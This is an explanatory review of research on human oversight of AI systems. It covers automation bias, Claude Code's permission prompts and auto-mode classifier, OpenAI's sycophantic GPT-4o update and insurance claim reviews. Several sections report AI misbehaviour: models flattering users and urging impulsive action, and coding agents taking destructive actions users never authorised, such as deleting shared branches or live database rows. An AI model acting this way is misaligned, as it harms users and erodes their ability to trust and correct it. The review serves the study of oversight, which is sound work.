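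Even the warnings that worked didn't make participants report greater awareness of manipulation. People seem able to give better verdicts without quite knowing why. That is welcome if the aim is to prevent a bad purchase, but less satisfactory if their verdicts are supposed to express considered values, because the warning program then influences which values they choose. The researchers recognise this danger and want independent audits of both the warning program and the assistant.

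### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

An explanation should help a reviewer find a faulty step in an AI's reasoning, but only if the reviewer examines it. Lane and Boussioux found that written reasons could increase reliance on the AI's recommendation.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measures the effects of an AI's answer and an explanation separately. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. The AI's answer improved their accuracy to 49.8%, far below the 76% that the researchers had told them the AI achieved. The explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues. Longer explanations made their 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

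Explanations may affect experts and laypeople differently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. With explanations from a language model, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians did not show this pattern. If those figures are percentage points, explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

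Some explanations make little difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty, and no explanation. The three groups reported almost the same confidence in their decisions, between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, and did not differ significantly in how much they said they relied on the AI. These results give no sign that explaining the AI's uncertainty made people more cautious, though they don't show how often people followed wrong advice.

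Displaying uncertainty is meant to help reviewers decide where to spend their time. If the AI is right 95% of the time when it reports high confidence and 60% when it reports low confidence, they can focus on the low-confidence answers. This helps only if they can do better than the AI on those answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted more of the recommendations with high confidence scores but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also describes evidence that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

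People may also give less weight to an AI's stated confidence than to the accuracy they have seen for themselves. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that the AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more strongly than its stated confidence did. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), stated confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched to the AI's answer, though its influence depended substantially on the quality of the explanation. A confidence score may therefore do little to make a reviewer more attentive after a month of seeing the AI succeed.

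The way uncertainty is displayed can have unexpected effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with three displays, which marked uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations that the answer described, or on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking elsewhere.

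That last effect is a serious problem for oversight. An outside source can sometimes reveal a mistake that the AI makes confidently, but the AI's own uncertainty display can't. A developer who adds such a display should measure whether people still open the underlying records, as well as whether they feel better informed.

### Offering evidence or withholding the recommendation

Miller's proposal and Koon's pre-conclusive tools would give people evidence without a recommendation, but few experiments have tested this design directly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust even when the source gave little support for the answer. People may treat a citation as a sign of quality without opening the source.

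The list of three unranked answers that Shi and colleagues tested comes close, but people who saw it corrected fewer of the AI's errors. The researchers also tested a method in which the AI divided a question into smaller tasks and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to the person. Committees given the smaller tasks were right on 21.8% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 36.2% for unassisted committees. This comparison doesn't establish that the method caused the difference either.

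The detailed results suggest why these methods disappointed. When the AI's favourite answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another, worse than picking at random. The favourite must have been persuasive even though nothing marked it as such. On one set of questions, the AI also supplied its own answers to 96% of the smaller tasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

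Both methods raised accuracy on questions that the AI got right. Committees correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without assistance, but 81.2% when they saw several answers and 84.9% when they had smaller tasks. They became better at recognising safe plans, so a manager who looked only at total accuracy could miss the decline on unsafe ones, even though approving an unsafe plan may do much more harm than rejecting a safe one.

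An AI can also decline to advise on some cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment with personal finance decisions in which the AI withheld advice on some decisions for one group and always gave it to the other. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, so a single average would be misleading. The researchers argue that the extra mental work kept people engaged, but their main concern was experts who gradually stop using an AI's advice. People can be engaged in that sense without scrutinizing the advice, so only a test with wrong advice would show whether people who sometimes decide alone also catch more errors.

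### Changing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies that include friction at the moment of decision, limits on what needs approval, monitoring, training, rest, and changes to reviewers' roles. Most come from earlier research, and the paper marks the ones they invented, such as tracking whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise. A precedent does not show that a remedy works, and the paper does not report trials in which these remedies improved the oversight of AI agents.

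#### Fewer and larger requests

An organisation can let an agent take harmless steps alone and ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement. It can also have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues think this helps people evaluate related actions, and it should reduce approval fatigue by interrupting them less often.

Batches should help because they interrupt the reviewer less often. Suppose $1.20 of the reviewer's $2 cost per check comes from dropping other work and remembering what the agent was doing, and the other 80 cents from reading. If the agent presents each action separately, checking is worth the cost only if at least 0.5% of actions contain an error. If it presents 40 actions together, the reviewer incurs the $1.20 only once, and checking is worth the cost at error rates as low as about 0.21%.

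This assumes that the reviewer reads all 40. Someone who gives a large batch the same ten seconds as a small request will catch less. Batch review also comes too late for irreversible actions, such as sending a letter, which still need approval in advance. Finally, one click now covers 40 actions, so it gives a developer who trains on it even less information about which actions the reviewer considered good.

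#### Planted errors as a safeguard

The experiments on wrong advice test people with planted errors, and an employer can run similar tests on real reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses an error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Neely also proposes setting thresholds at which the machine must defer.

Tests with planted errors need many cases. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. If they find 40 of 50, the range is about 67% to 89%. An official who handles 40 files a day, 1% of which contain a planted error, will take 125 working days to see 50 of them. An office will usually get a reliable rate for its team sooner than for any one reviewer. By the time it has a reliable rate for one reviewer, that person's attention may have changed.

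Planted errors also need careful design to resemble real ones. A reviewer may become good at spotting impossible birth dates but still not notice that a summary omits a hospital stay. The office has to correct every planted error before it affects an applicant.

Support for using these tests as a safeguard, rather than as a measurement, comes mainly from theory, such as Yin and colleagues' proof about bonuses. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Reviewers who fear a bad score may reject more outputs of every kind, so employers should also count the sound outputs that reviewers reject.

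#### Rest and rotation

Breaks and shifts aim to reduce fatigue. Rotation moves people to another task, or has them do the same task without AI for a while. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and several other measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgement in the moment, so tired reviewers don't have to notice that they are tired.

One drawback of rotating reviewers is lost knowledge. A reviewer who takes over a long-running agent needs to know what it has already done, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn the state of the process. Rotation should therefore work better for separate housing files than for an agent's half-finished project. An employer could test rotation cheaply by assigning it to some teams at random and comparing how many planted errors each team finds.

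#### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But some errors may be impossible to see from the file. If 10% of errors are of that kind, each reviewer still misses 20% overall, and their other misses are independent, about 11% get past both.

Reviewers may also miss the same errors because the same AI has influenced them. Even the three-person committees that Shi and colleagues studied corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes after assistance. It would therefore make sense for the second reviewer to judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict. This takes more work than confirming a judgment already made.

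Two reviewers may also rely on each other. In the example with an error rate of 2%, a check is worth $8 to a lone reviewer. If a colleague will catch 80% of whatever gets through, and the first reviewer suffers only when an error gets past both, the check is worth $1.60, less than the $2 it costs. If both reviewers reason this way, at most one will check, and the office will pay two salaries for about the same protection as before.

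#### Separating reviewers from those who gain

People who use an AI agent often want to finish their own work, but they also have to stop the agent when something looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving oversight to someone who does not benefit from approval and removing targets that reward volume. A bonus for closing cases can cancel out a reviewer's reason to check. For example, if finding an error saves the reviewer $500 but the resulting delay costs them $400 of their bonus, the check is worth only $100 to them instead of $500.

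Shaw and Nave's experiment offers some support for better incentives, since rewards combined with feedback made people more selective about the AI's answers. It did not test separate reviewers. A separate reviewer may know less about the task and may approve work because they can't judge it. Separate review works best if the reviewer has the relevant expertise and the authority to delay the work, both of which cost money.

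| Design | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or asking for advice | Automation bias | Tested: less wrong advice followed in Buçinca and colleagues; no benefit from answering first in the heart-sound trial that Neely describes | Time, complexity and perhaps some good advice lost |
| Questions about a plan | Skimming | Tested: conflicting analyses in Ghosh and colleagues | An extra step, with no measured rise in mental effort |
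| Warnings on particular outputs | Attention in the wrong place | Tested: benefits in Qazi and colleagues and *AI Watchdog* | Extra models, and possible neglect of outputs without a warning |
| Explanations | Advice that people can't examine | Tested: often more confidence without more accuracy | Reading time, and greater harm to laypeople when the AI is wrong |
| Displayed uncertainty | Misplaced trust | Tested: mixed, with less outside checking in one version | Reliance on the AI's account of its own doubts |
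| Several answers or smaller tasks | Anchoring on one recommendation | Compared without a clean experiment: fewer AI errors corrected in Shi and colleagues | More reading |
| Withheld advice | Disengagement | Tested: effects differ with people's view of their own expertise | More mental work |
| Fewer and larger requests | Approval fatigue | Proposed | Later discovery of errors and a less informative approval signal |
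| Planted errors | Complacency | Established as a research method; proposed as a safeguard | Staff time, surveillance and possible distrust of sound outputs |
| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue | Proposed for AI agents | Handover time |
| Second reviewer | One person's mistakes | Proposed for consequential actions | More staff, who may rely on each other |
| Reviewer with no stake in approval | Pressure to approve | Proposed | Less knowledge of the work |

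## Approval records from coding agents and chatbots

Most of these experiments gave people invented cases for about an hour. Companies that sell AI agents and chatbots can observe people in conditions closer to ordinary work, because their software records what users approve and reject. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such records for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer.

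### How a coding agent asks for permission

Claude Code carries out a developer's request in steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default settings required the developer to approve every edit and command. The program pauses and shows the command in a permission prompt. The developer can approve it, reject it or allow such commands without further prompts.

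Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mistake that a developer could catch by reading the approval prompt. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", a branch being a separate line of work on the same code. The agent wrote a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A developer who approves that command without reading it may delete a colleague's work.

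Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts, which the developer approves or rejects as a whole.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company interprets the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click through reflexively, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

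That concession makes the 97% approval rate very hard to interpret. If 1% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without reading it. If 3% are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, the rate Anthropic observed. But a person who rejected 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, and would let through about 29 of every 30 bad ones. Nobody can tell these two reviewers apart without knowing which requests were bad.

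The rejected plans are a better sign that people are thinking, because a plan is readable prose and sets the direction of the work. But a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan contained 16 separate choices, and a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would reject 39% of plans without giving any choice more attention than a command gets. Users may also reject a plan because that is an easy way to ask for a revision.

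Users' settings are stronger evidence that people don't want to review every action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Those sessions barely count toward the 97% figure, which mainly describes people who kept at least some prompts.

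Settings data can't show whether a developer thought carefully before switching off an agent's approval prompts. A developer who does this on an isolated test machine may have considered it carefully, while someone who does it on a work computer to stop the interruptions has decided in a moment of irritation what the agent may do, perhaps for months.

### One dangerous command in each session

A planted-error test avoids the problem with approval rates because the researchers know which request is bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The researchers changed only the text on the screen,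 so approving the command did no harm.

They also ran the commands through the classifier behind "auto mode", a setting in which an AI model allows or blocks each action. Anthropic published the totals and two of the four combinations, and the other two can be found by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
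| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The test planted only one error per session, so it is closer to ordinary work than the experiments on wrong advice, which planted far more.

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

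Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue and complacency would both produce such a drop. Part of it may also be a selection effect, if the testers who clicked fastest were the most likely to reach 50 prompts.

Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, before a long session could have tired them. They would still have approved most dangerous commands if a rest break had restored everyone to their early performance. Fatigue within the session can therefore explain only a small part of the failure, though some testers may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work.

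The result also gives a rough idea of what a developer could learn from permission clicks. If users approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86% of dangerous ones, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to approve an ordinary request as a dangerous one, but about 4.5 times as likely to reject a dangerous request as an ordinary one. These ratios are approximate because they combine test results with records of real use, but the pattern matches the earlier model, in which rejections are more informative than approvals.

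### How far to trust the test

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if people let it run for longer. The company reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code contributions. Anthropic designed the comparison and published it in the post that announced the new default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The testers risked only a poor evaluation, whereas a developer who approves the deletion of a real database may lose weeks of work. Real developers might therefore block more than 13.6%. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

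The test also used only one kind of error, a command whose danger was clear from its text, which is what the classifier exists to block. An earlier version did somewhat worse on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while Anthropic's employees were using it. Anthropic reported that this version missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the history of the shared project.

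Developers have an advantage in catching errors of this kind because they know what they meant. They could not use this advantage in the test with planted commands, because the commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted and the testers had no projects of their own to protect.

The classifier probably didn't score well by blocking nearly everything, because the earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real, harmless actions by Anthropic's employees. The published results don't include how often the testers blocked harmless actions.

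Records of real sessions support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose the mode themselves, and if they keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions could contain more serious harm even when the reviews help.

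### The new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Large organisations could still choose whether to adopt it. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without approval. Most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, then reasons at more length about anything it flags. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval.

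The engineers give the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's actions. They withhold Claude's explanations so that these can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. People who read an agent's persuasive account of its own work don't have this protection.

The change makes the user a switch instead of a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. It also gives more influence to whoever writes the classifier's rules. The default configuration contains more than twenty rules about what to block, including deleting cloud storage in bulk and disabling security logs. Users can edit these rules, and a team that reads and adapts them has deliberately chosen which risks to accept. If a team never opens the list, it adopts Anthropic's choice, which is value-function selection by default, though this may well protect the team better than its members' own clicks did.

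Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Its engineers had earlier acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The advice is sensible, but a prompt before each high-stakes command won't be enough if people treat it as the testers did. Fewer prompts may help users notice the ones that remain. But if Bainbridge's argument applies here, people who seldom review commands will also get worse at it, and the test can't show which effect is larger.

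### Whether experienced users stop watching

Developers who approve fewer actions may still supervise the agent, because they can interrupt it while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

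Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That change would be good for oversight, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test, so people in other fields might not be able to supervise agents this way.

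The rate per turn also depends on how long turns last. If experienced users' turns were twice as long as beginners', their 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than the beginners' 5%. Many interruptions are also not corrections. Across all users, the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical information or correct something. People interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

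The rise in automatic approval fits the definition of complacency, but whether it does harm depends on whether users later catch the mistakes they would have caught earlier. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so the employees may have been right to intervene less.

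When users monitor an agent instead of approving its actions in advance, a command can finish before anyone interrupts it, and the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. This matters most for irreversible actions. They seem to be rare, at 0.8% of the actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models, but one can still do serious harm. Researchers could measure how much protection monitoring gives by planting errors in experienced users' sessions and having some users approve each action while others only monitor.

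Agents can also prompt oversight by stopping themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. Choosing an approach is more like reviewing a plan than answering a permission prompt, so people may give it more thought. But if the agent asks only when it is uncertain, it will not ask about the mistakes it makes confidently.

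Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits from that advice, but the tester study supports it. Neither study shows that monitoring catches more dangerous actions than approval does.

### Thumbs-up as a reward

A permission click decides what an agent does next, and Anthropic's posts don't describe training Claude on such clicks. OpenAI, however, has described using users' approval to train an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT in early 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honest help. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

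OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each of which scores a response for a quality such as correctness or safety. The weights on these signals determine which responses earn the highest reward. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

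A small example shows how that can happen. The numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. If w is the weight on users' clicks, a response earns

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × click score

An honest response has a main score of 0.8 and a click score of 0.5, while a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.9. The combined score gives the click score a weight of w and the main score a weight of 1 − w. At w = 0.2, the honest response scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At w = 0.4, the flattering one does, by 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses when w passes one third, even though the main and click scores stay the same. In a real system, a modest change in weights could also have a large effect on which behaviour scores highest.

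OpenAI reviewed the update before release but did not stop it. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, while a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

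Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between responses, and how much people use the model. OpenAI therefore used users' approval both to train the model and to judge the result. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will look better in these trials.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

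The clicks were only one of several changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have played a part. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse. But OpenAI had the data to know and little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation, so its account is good evidence that approvals can help push a model in a direction its developer did not intend. It doesn't show that the people who clicked were careless or tired, since they may have read the flattering answers in full and liked them.

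### What people reward in a conversation

Later research suggests that the preference for agreeable answers is widespread. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to flatter to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions.

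In separate tests, the accuracy-first version kept to correct answers much better when a simulated user pushed back. Its final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering one. But participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, rating it 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. They also rated it less respectful than any of the others.

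People were less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of their discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the version without special instructions. The difference across all four versions was just short of statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. If the difference is real, and if some of those people had reconsidered a weak argument, then users may give an assistant lower ratings for making them deliberate.

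Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its willingness to disagree. They also measured accuracy and ratings in different tasks, so nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The two flattering versions were rated no higher than the one without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views on more than 70% of benchmark questions. Extra flattery may therefore bring little extra approval once a model is agreeable, which would weaken the pressure on developers to make models more flattering.

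Many people choose a sycophantic assistant even when they can compare it directly with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have known what they were choosing, so asking people to pay closer attention might not change the result.

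*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. The study's 2025 preprint adds that such conversations increased trust in the AI, which gives developers an incentive to keep it sycophantic.

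### Ratings of disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with people who let an AI make their value judgements. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. For example, Claude might declare that a user's partner is "toxic" and tell the user to leave, without asking what the user wants from the relationship.

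Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings were still above average if people had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. People often expressed regret in these low-rated conversations. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said "it wasn't me". People can therefore correct their verdict once they notice the harm, but a developer who collects the rating before then will record approval.

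Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative answers to the same questions, so they can't tell whether people would have preferred a less disempowering response. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The share of risky conversations in this feedback rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause. It could have come from a feedback loop, or from a change in who leaves ratings or what they feel able to discuss.

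They also tested whether a model trained to predict preferences would pass this bias on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best from progressively larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share among the chosen answers should have risen as the sets grew, but it changed very little. The model didn't appear to favour disempowering answers, but it didn't reliably discourage them either. It was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have cancelled out the bias in users' raw ratings.

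### From approvals back to attention

This evidence supports two parts of the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose. The tester study makes careless approval of an agent's actions very plausible. OpenAI's account shows that approvals were used in training and apparently helped make a model more pleasing. But these are different products and different kinds of approval, and none of the studies follows a single system from careless approval through retraining to its next reviewers. There is still no direct evidence that those reviewers would become less careful.

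The research on flattery fits a simpler explanation, that people reward what they enjoy even when they are paying attention. This could distort training just as badly as carelessness. Rest breaks and fewer prompts might reduce careless clicks, but to counter a taste for flattery, developers have to measure something other than approval.

Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic studied a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 in which people sought personal guidance. The rate of sycophantic behaviour was 9% overall, but 25% in conversations about relationships (cited in Willison, 2026). After Anthropic added training data aimed at this problem, Opus 4.7's rate in relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor.

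Such corrections depend on somebody noticing the fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users noticed flattery and complained that they could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluations, although others valued its validation. The changes to GPT-4o were conspicuous enough for OpenAI to recognise them within days. If a coding agent's summaries gradually left out more of the awkward details, its users would have much less to complain about, and their approval rate might even rise.

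## Review times and override rates in insurance, medicine and government

Insurers, hospitals and public bodies also keep records when staff review a computer's proposals. These usually include how long each review took and how often staff overrode the system, and occasionally whether the overrides were right. Few institutions plant errors as Anthropic did with its coding agent, so readers generally don't know how many of the system's outputs were wrong.

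### What the numbers can establish

An override rate depends on the system as well as on the reviewers:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong. As before, c and s are the shares of wrong and correct outputs that reviewers overturn. Someone who knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. Three invented offices could all override 2% of outputs:

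| Office | Wrong outputs (e) | Wrong outputs overturned (c) | Correct outputs overturned (s) | Overrides that were right | Errors left per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 180 |
| C | 0% | – | 2% | 0% | 20 |

An auditor who checked only the overrides would find the problem in office C, but offices A and B would look equally good. To tell A and B apart, the auditor would also have to check some cases where the reviewer agreed with the system.

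A short review time can show that the reviewer didn't read the file, for example if the review lasted two seconds and the file takes two minutes to read. This proves carelessness only if the decision required reading the file, since a clerk checking whether a form is dated may need just a second. A long review time doesn't prove deliberation, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was away.

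### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

More than a decade earlier, Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, and his team had listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. The software flagged claims that didn't match. PXDX therefore applied a list of rules, but its doctors were in much the same position as people who approve an AI's output. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches, and one said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

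The average could include a few careful reviews, but if a proper review took two minutes, at most 1% of the claims could have received one, even if the doctors spent no time on the others. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

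Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled, so a doctor who opened files would have fallen behind. The savings also depended on doctors not opening the files. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, which made it cheaper to pay many small claims than to deny them. Muney said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors.

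Cigna's managers did weigh the reasons for and against the standard itself. In 2014, they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that it would cause more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged in their presentation that customers would have a negative experience and might pay more, and Cigna added the test. The doctors then signed the denials without judging whether the standard suited the particular patient.

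Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Muney defended PXDX as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

His defence could be right for most of the claims, because the documents count denials without showing which were mistaken. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so even if every appeal succeeded, nobody would know how many of the other denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor then read his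 medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case shows that a denied patient's file could contain a good reason to pay, but not how often this happened.

Members of Cigna's health plans later sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical publication, they argued that it had failed to give claims the thorough and fair review that state rules require. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

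### Clerks who disagreed with the computer

Polish job centre clerks interviewed the people whose cases they handled, so they had much more information about them. The labour ministry's profiling tool took account of where people lived and whether they had a disability, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. The clerk had to fit each person's circumstances into fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22, the Berlin research institute HIIG reports. The software then put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

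Clerks reportedly changed the computer's choice only rarely, but automation bias may not be the reason. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch. People who think a tool is useless are unlikely to follow it because they trust it too much. However, these figures describe job centres rather than individual clerks, and some centres may have disliked the extra paperwork more than the results.

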